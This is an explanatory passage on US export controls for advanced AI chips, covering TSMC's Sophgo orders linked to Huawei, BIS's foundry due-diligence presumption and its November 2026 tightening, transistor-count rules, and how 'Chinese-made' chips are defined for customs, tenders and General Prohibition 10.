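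BIS said that foundries can't definitively determine whether a chip is over the limit. That would not be a complete defense for a foundry, because a company can be legally required to ask questions before it is certain. A foundry that couldn't prove a customer was lying could still have had good reason to check.

### What TSMC could have noticed

**Performance.** A foundry can estimate a range for performance if it can count the arithmetic units in the layout. Suppose a die has 100,000 units, each able to multiply and add 16-bit numbers once per clock cycle. Its TPP depends on its clock speed:

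- 1 GHz: 2 × 100,000 × 1 billion = 200 trillion operations per second, a TPP of 3,200
- 1.5 GHz: 300 trillion, a TPP of 4,800
- 2 GHz: 400 trillion, a TPP of 6,400

AI processors made on a 7 nm process commonly run at 1 to 2 GHz, so this layout could belong to a chip on either side of the 4,800 limit. BIS is right that the file doesn't show which side. But a foundry with this estimate would know that the design was close enough to the limit to justify asking for simulation results and, later, measurements from working samples.

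Until November 2026, TSMC could examine the computing power and other technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs to decide whether they fell outside US controls, according to The Standard's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The article doesn't explain how accurate these checks were or whether TSMC had applied them to Sophgo. The word "independently" in TSMC's annual report may mean that TSMC can check a chip only with the customer's help, in which case a dishonest customer could mislead it.

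A confidentiality clause is a weaker excuse than it seems for a foundry that did not check a customer's design. The foundry already has to process the whole design file to check every layer against its spacing rules and adjust the shapes before making masks. A contract can restrict other uses of the file, but the foundry helps write that contract. In 2023, losing an order would have cost TSMC revenue because its 7 nm lines had spare capacity. But Chinese designers had few other foundries to choose from, so TSMC could have required permission to check their designs for export compliance.

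Customers have good reason to restrict what TSMC's engineers can study in their circuits, because TSMC also makes chips for their competitors. A narrow clause allowing a small compliance team to count arithmetic units and memory connections would reveal much less. BIS would probably not treat an ordinary confidentiality clause as a deliberate effort to avoid the facts, but it might if the foundry already had suspicions and used the clause as a reason not to pursue them.

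**Die size and packaging.** A foundry always knows the area of a die, because it has to fit the dies onto the wafer. If Sophgo's die had the 665 mm² that Epoch AI reports for the logic dies in the Ascend 910C, TSMC could have estimated its transistor count in two ways:

- At N7's peak density: 665 × 91 million ≈ 60.5 billion
- At the density Nvidia achieved in the A100: 665 × 66 million ≈ 44 billion

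The peak-density estimate is above Red Flag 19's threshold of 50 billion transistors, but the more realistic estimate is below it. TSMC could therefore have accepted an honest transistor count from Sophgo and concluded that the flag didn't apply. The 910C, which contains two such dies, would have about 88 billion transistors, but a foundry that sold the dies separately might not know that anyone planned to combine them.

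Even so, the die's size should have prompted questions. Phone processors are usually little more than 100 mm². Few products other than AI accelerators and graphics processors need a 7 nm die larger than 600 mm², and most of those are server processors or network switches. A die built for HBM is also fairly easy to recognize if the foundry is allowed to inspect it, because the memory industry has standardized the pattern of contacts that connect a processor to an HBM stack.

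Moolenaar's letter describes exports of unpackaged dies. A foundry that sells unpackaged dies can ask which company will package them and with what memory. TSMC's own packaging capacity for AI chips was scarce in 2023 and 2024, and honest designers were also looking for packaging elsewhere, so an order for bare dies was not suspicious in itself.

TSMC could have compared Sophgo's order with an earlier Huawei AI chip, the original Ascend 910, which it had made before the 2020 cutoff. This is the weakest of the points against TSMC. The two generations have very different dies, so a search for matching layouts would probably have found nothing. An engineer might have recognized the style of Huawei's cores, but only if someone had a reason to compare the two designs.

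The size of the order should have raised the question of who was buying the finished chips. TechInsights estimated that Nvidia, the dominant supplier, shipped about 3.8 million data-center GPUs in 2023. If Heim's figure is right, Sophgo ordered nearly three million large AI dies over about two years, though it was not one of the world's main suppliers of AI chips. Sales of $500 million over two years would average about $250 million a year, while MetaX, a more prominent Chinese GPU designer, paid its largest wafer supplier about $55 million in 2024.

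In TSMC's defense, the orders were worth only about 0.3% of its revenue in 2023 and 2024, and the company makes nearly 12,000 different products a year for more than 500 customers. The orders may also have grown gradually. But very few of those products can have been 7 nm dies of this size for Chinese customers, so a compliance team could have reviewed them individually.

Background checks would have been less useful, because Sophgo had staff and products of its own. A check for empty offices or newly registered companies would have cleared it. The 2026 Senate letter refers to a "shell entity", and Moolenaar's 2025 letter to a "Huawei shell company", but a shell company normally has no real business.

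TSMC's guidance now requires staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, according to The Standard. The guidance also covers orders placed through overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries. A foundry can evidently collect much of this information when it has to, although a customer working for a hidden buyer could lie about the packaging and shipping. TSMC could also have bought Huawei accelerators and opened them, as TechInsights did. This would have revealed the problem only after the dies had reached Huawei, but perhaps in time to stop later shipments.

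Heim's criticism doesn't depend on any of these checks. TSMC knew that Sophgo was headquartered in China, and Heim argued that it should not have made this AI design for any Chinese company. The 910C reportedly performs about 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 400 trillion per die. That gives each die a TPP of 6,400, well above the limit of 4,800. On this view, TSMC would have needed a license even if Sophgo had been the real customer.

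Until November 17, 2023, the US limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Some of the dies TSMC made in 2023 may therefore have been legal to ship to Sophgo before that date, though not to Huawei.

Based on the public evidence, TSMC probably had reason to ask hard questions about the chip's performance and about who was buying so many. The evidence that it had reason to suspect Huawei in particular is much weaker. What TSMC asked and what Sophgo answered are not public. If Sophgo gave TSMC convincing but false test results, TSMC's defense is stronger than it would seem judging by the dies alone.

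### Designing a weaker chip on purpose

The Chinese AI chip companies MetaX and Enflame submitted downgraded chip designs to TSMC in late 2023 to comply with US rules, according to two anonymous sources in a news agency report carried by The Straits Times (2024). MetaX's downgraded chip was called the C280. The same sources said that MetaX had run out of its most advanced GPU, the C500, in China earlier in 2024.

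The C500 shortage evidently didn't last, since MetaX's prospectus attributes 98% of its early 2025 revenue to that chip. MetaX may have found a new supply or sold a modified version under the old name.

The two companies had good reason to stay with TSMC, even if that meant settling for slower chips, because the alternative could have been no chips. The agency's sources said that SMIC was the only Chinese foundry able to make highly advanced GPUs in large numbers, and that until recently it had reserved all of that capacity for Huawei. In 2024 SMIC agreed to give a limited amount of it to AI chip companies that US sanctions had cut off from foreign foundries, such as Cambricon.

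Redesigning a chip to stay under a legal limit is lawful if the chip really is slower and the designer tells the foundry the truth about the chip and its buyers. Nvidia did this in 2022 with the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It sold the A800 in China until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. That December, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned that she would quickly restrict any chip redesigned to do AI work just below the limit. She was threatening to change the rule and did not accuse Nvidia of breaking it.

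When a customer misrepresents an order, the foundry bases its decision on a false statement. The customer might understate the chip's speed or conceal the company that will receive it. According to the US account of the Sophgo case, Sophgo hid the buyer. It is not publicly known whether Sophgo also gave false performance figures.

A design can be hard to place in either category. A designer might lower a chip's speed only in its software, so that a later update could restore it. Two dies might each be under the limit but exceed it once another company joins them in one package. In both cases, the foundry needs to know whether anyone intends to exceed the limit, which it can't tell from the silicon.

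Customers can measure a C280's speed by running AI models on it, but they don't test a die under its own name when it is built into another company's accelerator.

Before production, a foundry may be unable to tell an honestly downgraded chip from one with a false specification, because both arrive as a design file with a statement that the chip is below the limit. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that BIS has barred foundries from relying on such statements. Chinese designers that told the truth about a weaker chip have therefore lost this route to TSMC, along with any that lied.

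## How US rules put a presumption in place of verification

A foundry that can't tell an honest specification from a false one has to trust its customer or turn the order away. In January 2025, BIS removed most of that choice with its foundry due diligence rule, which requires foundries to treat every advanced logic chip as a controlled AI chip until a party that BIS trusts supplies evidence to the contrary.

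Under this rule, the foundry establishes who designed the chip, who will package it and roughly how many transistors the package will hold, but nobody has to measure the chip's speed. These facts are easier to establish than its speed, but they are only a rough guide to whether the chip is a powerful AI processor.

### How a foundry applies the presumption

The Bureau of Industry and Security required foundries and OSATs to comply from January 31, 2025. A distributor or server maker that sells the same chip doesn't have to presume anything. For a foundry, the procedure is as follows:

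1. Check whether the die is a logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. A planar 28 nm die is outside the rule.
2. If the die qualifies, presume that the chip belongs to category 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centers.
3. Look for one of the kinds of evidence in the table below, any of which overcomes the presumption.
4. If there is none, follow every license requirement that applies to 3A090.a chips.

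| Evidence | Who supplies it | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Performance datasheet | A designer that is "approved" or "authorized" | TPP and performance density below the limits of 3A090.a |
| Foundry's transistor count | The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries | Fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package |
| Packager's transistor count | An OSAT on a list that BIS has approved | Fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package |

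Category 3A090.a excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centers. This exclusion covers nearly every phone and car processor. But the words "for data centers" in step 2 mean the foundry has to presume a data-center purpose, so it can't clear a phone chip just by pointing out that the chip is for a phone.

BIS planned to raise the transistor limit for packages without HBM to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The January text gives no figure for 2028, though BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to continue.

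A low transistor count removes the presumption but doesn't change the chip's legal class. A chip with 25 billion transistors and a TPP of 4,800 is still in 3A090.a, and a foundry that ships it to China without a license breaks the rules.

### Why BIS chose node and transistor count

The legal limits for AI chips are limits on performance, but a foundry has to rely on its customer for performance figures. BIS therefore chose measures that the foundry can check itself or with the packaging company.

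The drawback is that neither measure is what BIS wants to control. A phone processor and an AI accelerator can be made with the same process and contain similar numbers of transistors.

### Counting transistors by area

BIS defines the approximated transistor count of a die as:

transistor density of the process × area of the die

The density is the peak for the process, about 91 million per square millimeter on TSMC's N7, so a 300 mm² die gives:

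300 × 91 million = 27.3 billion

This is under the limit of 30 billion, but two of these dies in one package count as 54.6 billion, which is over it. The total includes every logic die in the package that is made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or that has non-planar transistors. It excludes memory and older logic.

Because the limit applies to the transistor count of the whole package, a customer can't avoid it by ordering small dies and having another company combine them. The foundry can't attest to the count for a package it hasn't assembled, and a count from an outsourced packaging company (OSAT) that BIS hasn't approved doesn't overcome the presumption.

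The same limit allows very different die sizes on different processes:

| Process | Peak density, million transistors per mm² | Largest total die area under 30 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 12 nm | About 34 | About 880 mm² |
| TSMC N7 | About 91 | About 330 mm² |
| TSMC N3P | About 224 | About 134 mm² |

A single 12 nm die always passes, because no die can be much larger than 850 mm². On a 3 nm process, a phone processor comes fairly close to the limit. Xiaomi's XRING O1 has a 109 mm² die, which would count as 24.4 billion transistors at N3P's density, though Xiaomi says it actually has 19 billion.

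For borderline dies, BIS lets the foundry estimate the transistor count from the design file with ordinary verification software. A 400 mm² die on N7 counts as having 36.4 billion transistors by area. If its transistors were only as dense as those in Nvidia's A100, the software would count about 26.4 billion, and the chip would pass. The foundry can run this count only if the customer allows it.

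The Sophgo order is a good test of the rule because TSMC accepted it before the rule existed. If Sophgo's die was as large as those in Huawei's Ascend 910C, it would have counted as about twice the limit. BIS would not have accepted Sophgo's datasheet because Sophgo is a Chinese company. TSMC would have needed a license whatever Sophgo told it about the chip's speed or buyer.

The transistor count is a weaker test for smaller dies. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 mm², a performance density of about 6.04. A smaller 7 nm chip with the same density would reach a TPP of 1,600 at about 265 mm². It would fall under 3A090.a because its performance density would exceed 5.92, yet its approximated transistor count would be only 24.1 billion.

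A 7 nm die between roughly 265 and 330 mm² could therefore fall under the count limit and still be a controlled chip. A customer could mount many of them on circuit boards, one to a package. These boards would be clumsier than a few large accelerators, but they could still run AI models. BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a chip under the count limit would be an advanced AI chip. That seems right for chips above the main TPP limit of 4,800, but less so for small chips that are controlled because of their performance density.

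### How the type of transistor changes a chip's legal class

BIS calculates performance density using only the area of logic dies made on processes with non-planar transistors, which it calls the applicable die area. This stops designers from lowering a chip's performance density by adding a large, cheap die from an old process.

It also means that two packages with the same performance and the same total area can fall into different categories. Suppose a package has a TPP of 2,400, a 200 mm² computing die made at 7 nm, and a 300 mm² input-output die:

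- If the input-output die is planar 28 nm, the density is 2,400 ÷ 200 = 12, and the chip is in 3A090.a.
- If the input-output die is non-planar 12 nm, the density is 2,400 ÷ 500 = 4.8, and the chip is in 3A090.b, a milder category that requires licenses for fewer destinations.

A seller could move the first package into the milder category by falsely describing its 28 nm die as 12 nm.

The opposite lie works for a chip with a single die. Suppose a 400 mm² chip made at 14 nm has a TPP of 3,000. Its density of 7.5 puts it in 3A090.a. If its seller falsely claims it is a planar 28 nm chip, it has no applicable die area, so the density test doesn't apply. It would be controlled only if its TPP reached 4,800.

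A false claim about the process node would not fool the foundry that made the die, but it might fool a buyer, a reseller, a customs officer or a packaging company that receives dies from two foundries. Comparing the chip's claimed performance with that of a known chip helps. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip from 2015, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of at most 331 mm². Its total processing performance (TPP) was therefore 736, or about 2.2 per square millimeter. A supposed 28 nm chip that achieves 7.5 per square millimeter should raise suspicion, although designs have improved since 2015. A cross-section of the die would settle whether the chip is 28 nm.

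### Approved and authorized designers

An approved designer is one that the US government has vetted and put on a public list. The first list had 33 names. Most were large American companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet, with a few from Europe, Japan and Taiwan, including Infineon, Sony and MediaTek. It also included Block, a payments company that designs Bitcoin mining chips. A separate list of 24 approved OSATs included TSMC and Samsung, which package some of their own chips.

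A committee of several US agencies decides who joins. An applicant must describe its owners, joint ventures and any ties to governments or armed forces, and list the advanced chips it expects to make. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country can't join, because BIS reasoned that they could face significant pressure to give foundries false information.

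Authorized designers qualify without this vetting. Their headquarters must be in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, two groups of mostly allied countries that include Japan, Germany and South Korea. Neither they nor their ultimate parent may be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS every quarter, including the name and quantity of each chip that is, or is presumed to be, classified under 3A090.a.

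The foundry has to complete a form of 21 yes-or-no questions about each authorized designer. Some are basic checks for signs of a shell company, such as having no website or using a phone number from another country. Others cover whether the designer is ordering a quantity out of proportion to its size or paying more than the market price. Any "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag.

Once a designer qualifies, the foundry can accept its datasheet for a chip of any size. If Nvidia attests that a processor with 60 billion transistors is below the limits, the presumption no longer applies, although a foundry that knows this is false can't rely on the datasheet. For these companies, BIS has replaced checks on the chip with checks on the designer. This makes sense for a company such as Nvidia, which has a long record and a lot to lose, but it gives less assurance for an authorized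 designer that a foundry knows only from a questionnaire.

### Was the rule in force?

In the same week of January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The press has often confused it with the foundry rule, including in accounts of a letter that Representative John Moolenaar sent in August 2026. The two rules are separate but depended on each other. The foundry rule determined which chips a foundry had to treat as 3A090.a, and the Diffusion Rule required a license to send those chips anywhere in the world.

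BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It did not withdraw the foundry rule, so the presumption remained in effect, but the worldwide license requirement it relied on was now in doubt. Foundries had reason to be unsure what the rules required if they could not overcome the presumption for, say, an Israeli customer.

Even the rules for Chinese companies became unclear. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved an older license requirement for these companies into its own section of the regulations. So exporters asked whether BIS had suspended that requirement too.

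BIS answered on May 31, 2026, a year later, that it had not. According to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026), the guidance stated that a license was still required for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever they were located, as it had been since November 2023. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the same requirement applied to other controlled products that contain such chips.

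BIS kept amending the foundry rule, which is the best evidence that it considered the rule still in effect. Authorized status was meant to be temporary. After April 13, 2026, designers would have this status only if they had applied for approval, and only for 180 days from their application. Less than a week before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. BIS said that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

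On a literal reading, the 180-day limit favors designers that apply late. A designer that applies on December 31, 2026 would be authorized until June 29, 2027. One that applied in the spring of 2026 and is still waiting would lose its status at the start of 2027, because its 180 days would already have run out.

BIS also made drafting errors that probably made the rules harder for foundries to follow. The January license table applied the worldwide requirement to everything in category 3A090 except 3A090.a, which was the reverse of what BIS meant. BIS (2025) corrected this in February. Another passage has a similar error. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says the presumption stands if a package exceeds the transistor limit or if nobody reliable can confirm the count, but the corresponding sentence of the regulation refers to packages below the limit.

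### What changed on November 19, 2026

Until a rule change in November 2026, a Chinese designer that could never become approved or authorized could still get advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung. Its design had to be under the transistor count limit, and either the foundry or an approved OSAT had to package the chip and attest to the count.

In the summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says the change reduces the ways to overcome the presumption for chip designers in places that need a license for AI chips, and gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), the preamble specifies that designers can no longer overcome the presumption, unless they are approved or authorized, if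 they are located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or their ultimate parent has its headquarters there. These are US lists of countries that raise concerns over national security (D:1) or missile technology (D:4), or that are under a US arms embargo (D:5).

The table shows what this means for designers in different places.

| Designer's location and ultimate parent | Can its own datasheet clear a chip? | Can a low transistor count clear a chip? |
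|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, or a country in groups A:1 or A:5 | Yes, if authorized or approved | Not normally needed |
| China or another arms-embargoed country | No, and it can't become approved | Not since November 19 |
| Israel, or another D:1 or D:4 country outside groups A:1 and A:5 | Only if approved | Not since November 19 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Only if approved | Probably not since November 19 |

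The last row is uncertain because the summary and the preamble describe the affected group differently. The November rule added a license requirement for AI chips sent to these five countries, so chip designers there fit the summary's description. But none of the five is in group D:1, D:4 or D:5. A foundry with a customer in Singapore would be wise to ask BIS before relying on a transistor count.

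Ownership matters as much as location. A design company in Germany with a Chinese ultimate parent can't use a low count, and neither can a German company's design office in Shanghai.

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule at the same time, but it kept a worldwide license requirement for foundries and OSATs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the requirement as covering certain advanced chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. TSMC would therefore need a license even to pass such a chip to a packaging company in Taiwan. BIS also kept an exception for approved and authorized designers that lets companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them.

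Most of the rest of the rule concerns data centers that rent computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries, a service BIS had earlier treated as outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the press release from BIS (2026). WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so details may change.

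### Suspended orders at TSMC and Samsung

Within days, TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers they were pausing deliveries while they applied for licenses, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip unit, though the Financial Times did not establish that either had lost shipments. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and the pause extended to consumer electronics customers.

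The Straits Times reported that TSMC would also halt some orders from Chinese designers at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US license, and would mostly limit these designers to 28 nm and 40 nm. They also could not use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

The choice of 28 nm follows from the presumption, which doesn't apply to TSMC's 28 nm and 40 nm chips because their transistors are planar. It would be hard to build a powerful AI processor at these nodes. At the performance of Google's first TPU, a designer would need more than six 28 nm chips to reach a TPP of 4,800. TSMC also can't avoid the rule by using its 16 nm plant in Nanjing, because the rule covers transfers within a country.

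Morales relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had put several shipments on hold for both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. Morales described the 16/14 nm presumption as new, although it had existed since January 2025. The legal change was small for most designers outside the listed countries, and TSMC may only have been checking who owned them.

이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, described the use of approved OSATs as a fast track for designers in third countries, and reported fears in South Korea that restricting it would hurt business for Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies. An approved OSAT's attestation is worth much less if the designers who needed it can no longer use it. Six of the 24 companies on the original OSAT list are Korean, including Samsung.

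### Objections to the rule

A source told Nikkei Asia that the November rule reaches far beyond data-center chips, to phone processors, self-driving chips and other consumer electronics. This is true, and BIS can't easily fix it with a better transistor count. By BIS's formula, Xiaomi's 3 nm phone processor counts as about 24.4 billion transistors, and the smallest controlled 7 nm AI chip in the earlier example counts as 24.1 billion. Any limit low enough to stop the AI chip would also stop the phone processor. A performance test could separate them, but a foundry can't verify performance.

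Supporters can answer that BIS requires a license but does not ban the chips. An industry insider told the Financial Times that the US would probably approve licenses for phone chips but that the process could cause significant delays. A phone maker that launches a new model every year can lose most of a chip's useful life to a slow application. When BIS wrote the original rule, it expected 375 additional license applications a year. The November rule could lead to many more if every advanced phone, television and car chip from a Chinese designer needs a license.

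BIS could reduce the delay by testing a sample of a chip and then granting one license for all shipments of it. BIS would have to verify the chip's performance itself, which the presumption was meant to avoid, but only once per design.

Holland & Knight warns that designers of advanced chips based outside Taiwan and country groups A:1 and A:5, notably those in Israel, can't become authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Israel is probably excluded because it is on the missile technology list, D:4. No Israeli company was on the original approved list.

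The US government says these companies can apply for approval. Only those from arms-embargoed countries and Macau are ineligible, and a rejected company can still seek individual licenses. But BIS needed eight more months to process applications from designers that already qualified as authorized, so a new applicant may wait a long time. The approval committee also considers whether an applicant has a long history of buying advanced chips, which a startup doesn't have. Startups in Taiwan or Japan have an easier path for now, but they will also need to apply once the authorized status expires.

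This objection is the easiest to answer without weakening the controls. BIS could extend authorized status to Israeli designers, with the same quarterly reports, while it reviews their applications. This would add some risk of diversion, but a foundry would still have to screen each customer.

The rule depends heavily on where a company's headquarters and ultimate parent are. A dishonest buyer could recruit an existing designer in an allied country or set one up with local owners on paper. The vetting form covers parents, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, but the designer supplies much of the information. A secret agreement to resell the chips would not appear in any ownership record.

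The January 2025 rule also defined "foundry" and "OSAT" but not "designer". Who counts as the designer is therefore open to argument when a Chinese company hires a design-service firm in Taiwan that places the order in its own name. If the foundry treats the service firm as the designer, it could accept that firm's datasheet for a Chinese chip. TSMC's new guidance on orders through intermediaries suggests that it sees this risk.

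BIS argued in 2025 that companies in allied countries were less likely to misstate what their chips can do, because their governments also want to prevent diversion. It also expected the quarterly reports to reveal suspicious orders. Both points are reasonable, and a company that lies is easier to prosecute in Japan or Taiwan than in China. But someone at BIS would need time to compare the reports, and could notice an unusual quantity only after the foundry had shipped some of the chips.

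BIS can threaten TSMC and Samsung because both depend on American equipment and customers. It can't audit SMIC, which has little reason to file reports with BIS. A Chinese designer that loses access to TSMC will try to move to SMIC, where the presumption won't block it.

Supporters see this as part of the purpose. SMIC's advanced capacity is limited, and Huawei uses much of it. If designers of phone and car chips also have to compete for it, China may end up with fewer AI chips in total. But the extra orders would also give SMIC more revenue and experience with advanced processes, so the benefit to the United States depends on how quickly SMIC can expand. US limits on chipmaking equipment will affect the pace of that expansion more than anything TSMC does.

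## What counts as a Chinese-made AI chip, and how many there are

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. In September, Patel and colleagues put the year's output at 805,000. Part of the difference comes from guesses about factories that outsiders can't inspect. Another part may come from what counts as making a chip, because Huawei held a large stock of dies from TSMC that it could turn into finished chips without using any Chinese logic wafers.

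### Four meanings of "domestic chip"

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies and 128 GB of HBM. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix alongside logic dies from TSMC, which Huawei apparently got through Sophgo's orders. Because SMIC also made logic dies for Ascend chips, a buyer can't tell from the name "910C" who made the logic dies.

| Meaning of "domestic" | 910C with TSMC logic | 910C with SMIC logic | What could still be foreign |
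|---|---|---|---|
| Designed in China | Yes | Yes | All of the silicon |
| Etched in China | No | Logic yes, Korean memory no | Machines, software, licensed circuit blocks |
| Packaged in China | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Every die in the package |
| Free of foreign tools and licenses | No | No | Nothing |

The loosest meaning of "Chinese-made" in serious use is "designed in China". A buyer can learn from it who is able to fix or change the chip. By the same standard, Nvidia's processors are American, although most are made in Taiwan.

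A chip is "etched in China" if a factory in China patterned its wafers. This is the most useful meaning of "Chinese-made" for anyone who wants to know whether sanctions could stop production, but the answer depends on which wafers count. Patel and colleagues' figures imply that each 910C has eight stacks of HBM, and Epoch AI says the Samsung stacks were mostly eight memory dies high. Each 910C therefore has about 64 memory dies alongside its two logic dies. If the memory is Korean, SMIC's logic dies are a small minority of the silicon in a chip that most people would call SMIC-made.

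Foreign content is not necessarily smuggled. BIS announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance from December 31. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Including other suppliers and routes, they count 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Most of that memory entered China before the new controls applied, though they also say that Samsung's customers funneled it to Huawei, which was already on the Entity List.

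"Packaged in China" is easy to satisfy. A company could import every die, join them in Shenzhen and pass.

Every advanced Chinese chip probably depends on foreign tools or licenses. SMIC's lithography machines are Dutch, and Chinese memory makers bought American and Japanese equipment. Huawei has set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei has spent more than $9 billion on tools for its factories and for reverse engineering.

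"Chinese-made" is even less precise when it describes a server. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes the switch chips linking the 384 Ascends in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, on orders placed through shell companies, but they published no teardown to support this. If they are right, a rack of Ascends with purely Chinese processors would still depend on switch chips from Taiwan to work as one machine.

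### Customs origin follows the wafer

China adopted one of these meanings for customs in April 2025, during its tariff war with the United States. Importers needed to know whether chips designed in California and made in Taiwan would face China's retaliatory tariffs on American goods. The China Semiconductor Industry Association, a state-backed trade body, told its members in an "urgent notice" that the declared origin of any chip, packaged or not, is where its wafer was fabricated. Customs would therefore treat the chips that TSMC makes for AMD and Qualcomm as Taiwanese, according to *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs*, a Reuters report carried by InnovationAus.

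The reasoning comes from China's ordinary rules of origin. Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China's Semiconductor Market* includes an English version of these rules, under which origin depends on a change in the first four digits of the tariff code. Blank silicon wafers prepared for electronics fall under heading 3818. Once a factory builds circuits on them, they move to 8542, the heading for integrated circuits, and stay there through cutting and packaging. Building the circuits is therefore the last step that changes the heading.

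The notice favors foundries in China. Chen, a South China Morning Post reporter, wrote that it should give them a significant boost and could undermine President Trump's plan to bring chipmaking back to the United States. If a designer moved an order from Taiwan to TSMC's plant in Arizona, the chip would count as American instead of Taiwanese, and the designer's Chinese customers would pay the tariff.

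The rule only partly settles the origin of the 910C. Under it, the TSMC dies were Taiwanese when they entered China, and the HBM was presumably Korean. But a 910C assembled and sold inside China needs no import declaration, so nobody has to state an origin for the whole package. The association's wording also assumes a single wafer plant, while a 910C may contain silicon from three companies in two or three countries.

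### What a domestic label earns in a government tender

Government buyers use a different test, which China's State Council set out in notice 34 of 2025. Since January 2026, when a domestic product competes with a foreign one in a government tender, the buyer deducts 20% from the domestic product's price before comparing the bids. If a foreign accelerator costs 100,000 yuan, a domestic one has the lower price for comparison as long as it costs less than 125,000 yuan.

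A supplier claims the preference by signing a declaration. Zhangjiagang Ruijing Semiconductor signed one in April 2026, for a Shanghai tender for small batches of wafers made on old processes. It named SMIC as the plant for a batch of 25 wafers at 110 nm, gave the location as "Shanghai/Shenzhen", and stated that Chinese-made components accounted for at least 90% of the cost. It also declared that the wafers and photomasks were made in China, and accepted legal liability for any false statement.

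This form requires more than a chip designer's prospectus does, since the plant's name and address must match its business license. But a buyer still learns little about an AI chip from it. If the product is a server, the plant listed may be the one that assembled the server. The notes on the form let suppliers leave the cost share, key components and key processes blank until the government has set requirements for that type of product. HBM is among the most expensive parts of an accelerator, so a strict cost-share requirement could exclude a 910C with Korean memory, while a form with those entries left blank would not. No entry covers the machines in the factory.

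### Buying a Chinese AI chip under General Prohibition 10

US law treats an Ascend die made by TSMC as Chinese, while Chinese customs treats it as Taiwanese. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on May 13, defines a "PRC 3A090 IC" as a chip that meets the limits of category 3A090 and comes from a company that is located or headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The definition applies wherever the chip is made.

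General Prohibition 10 is an older part of the export regulations. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, transport, use or "otherwise service, in whole or in part" an item subject to US controls while knowing that someone has violated the rules in connection with it, or is about to. BIS used the guidance to supply the knowledge, in steps:

1. A Chinese designer's 3A090 chip is probably under US control through the foreign direct product rule.
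2. Someone therefore probably needed a license to send the design file to the foundry, and again to send the finished chip back to the designer, even if both companies are in China.
3. A license was also needed if one of certain companies on the Entity List, Huawei among them, took part in the deal.
4. Unless BIS granted those licenses, the chip probably exists because of a violation.
5. Everyone has now had notice of this, so anyone who deals in the chip risks breaking the law too.

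BIS listed the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples and said the list was not exhaustive. The list omits the original Ascend 910, presumably because TSMC could lawfully make that chip for Huawei until September 2020. The Ascend 950 came later, but its TPP of 8,000 puts it well inside the category. Penalties can include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. BIS exempted anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyze its capabilities, for example through destructive testing, which protects teardown laboratories.

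Under this reading, SMIC would need a license even to transfer a finished Ascend chip to Huawei in Shanghai. BIS has no practical way to make SMIC apply for one, so it put pressure on buyers instead.

#### How far the prohibition reaches

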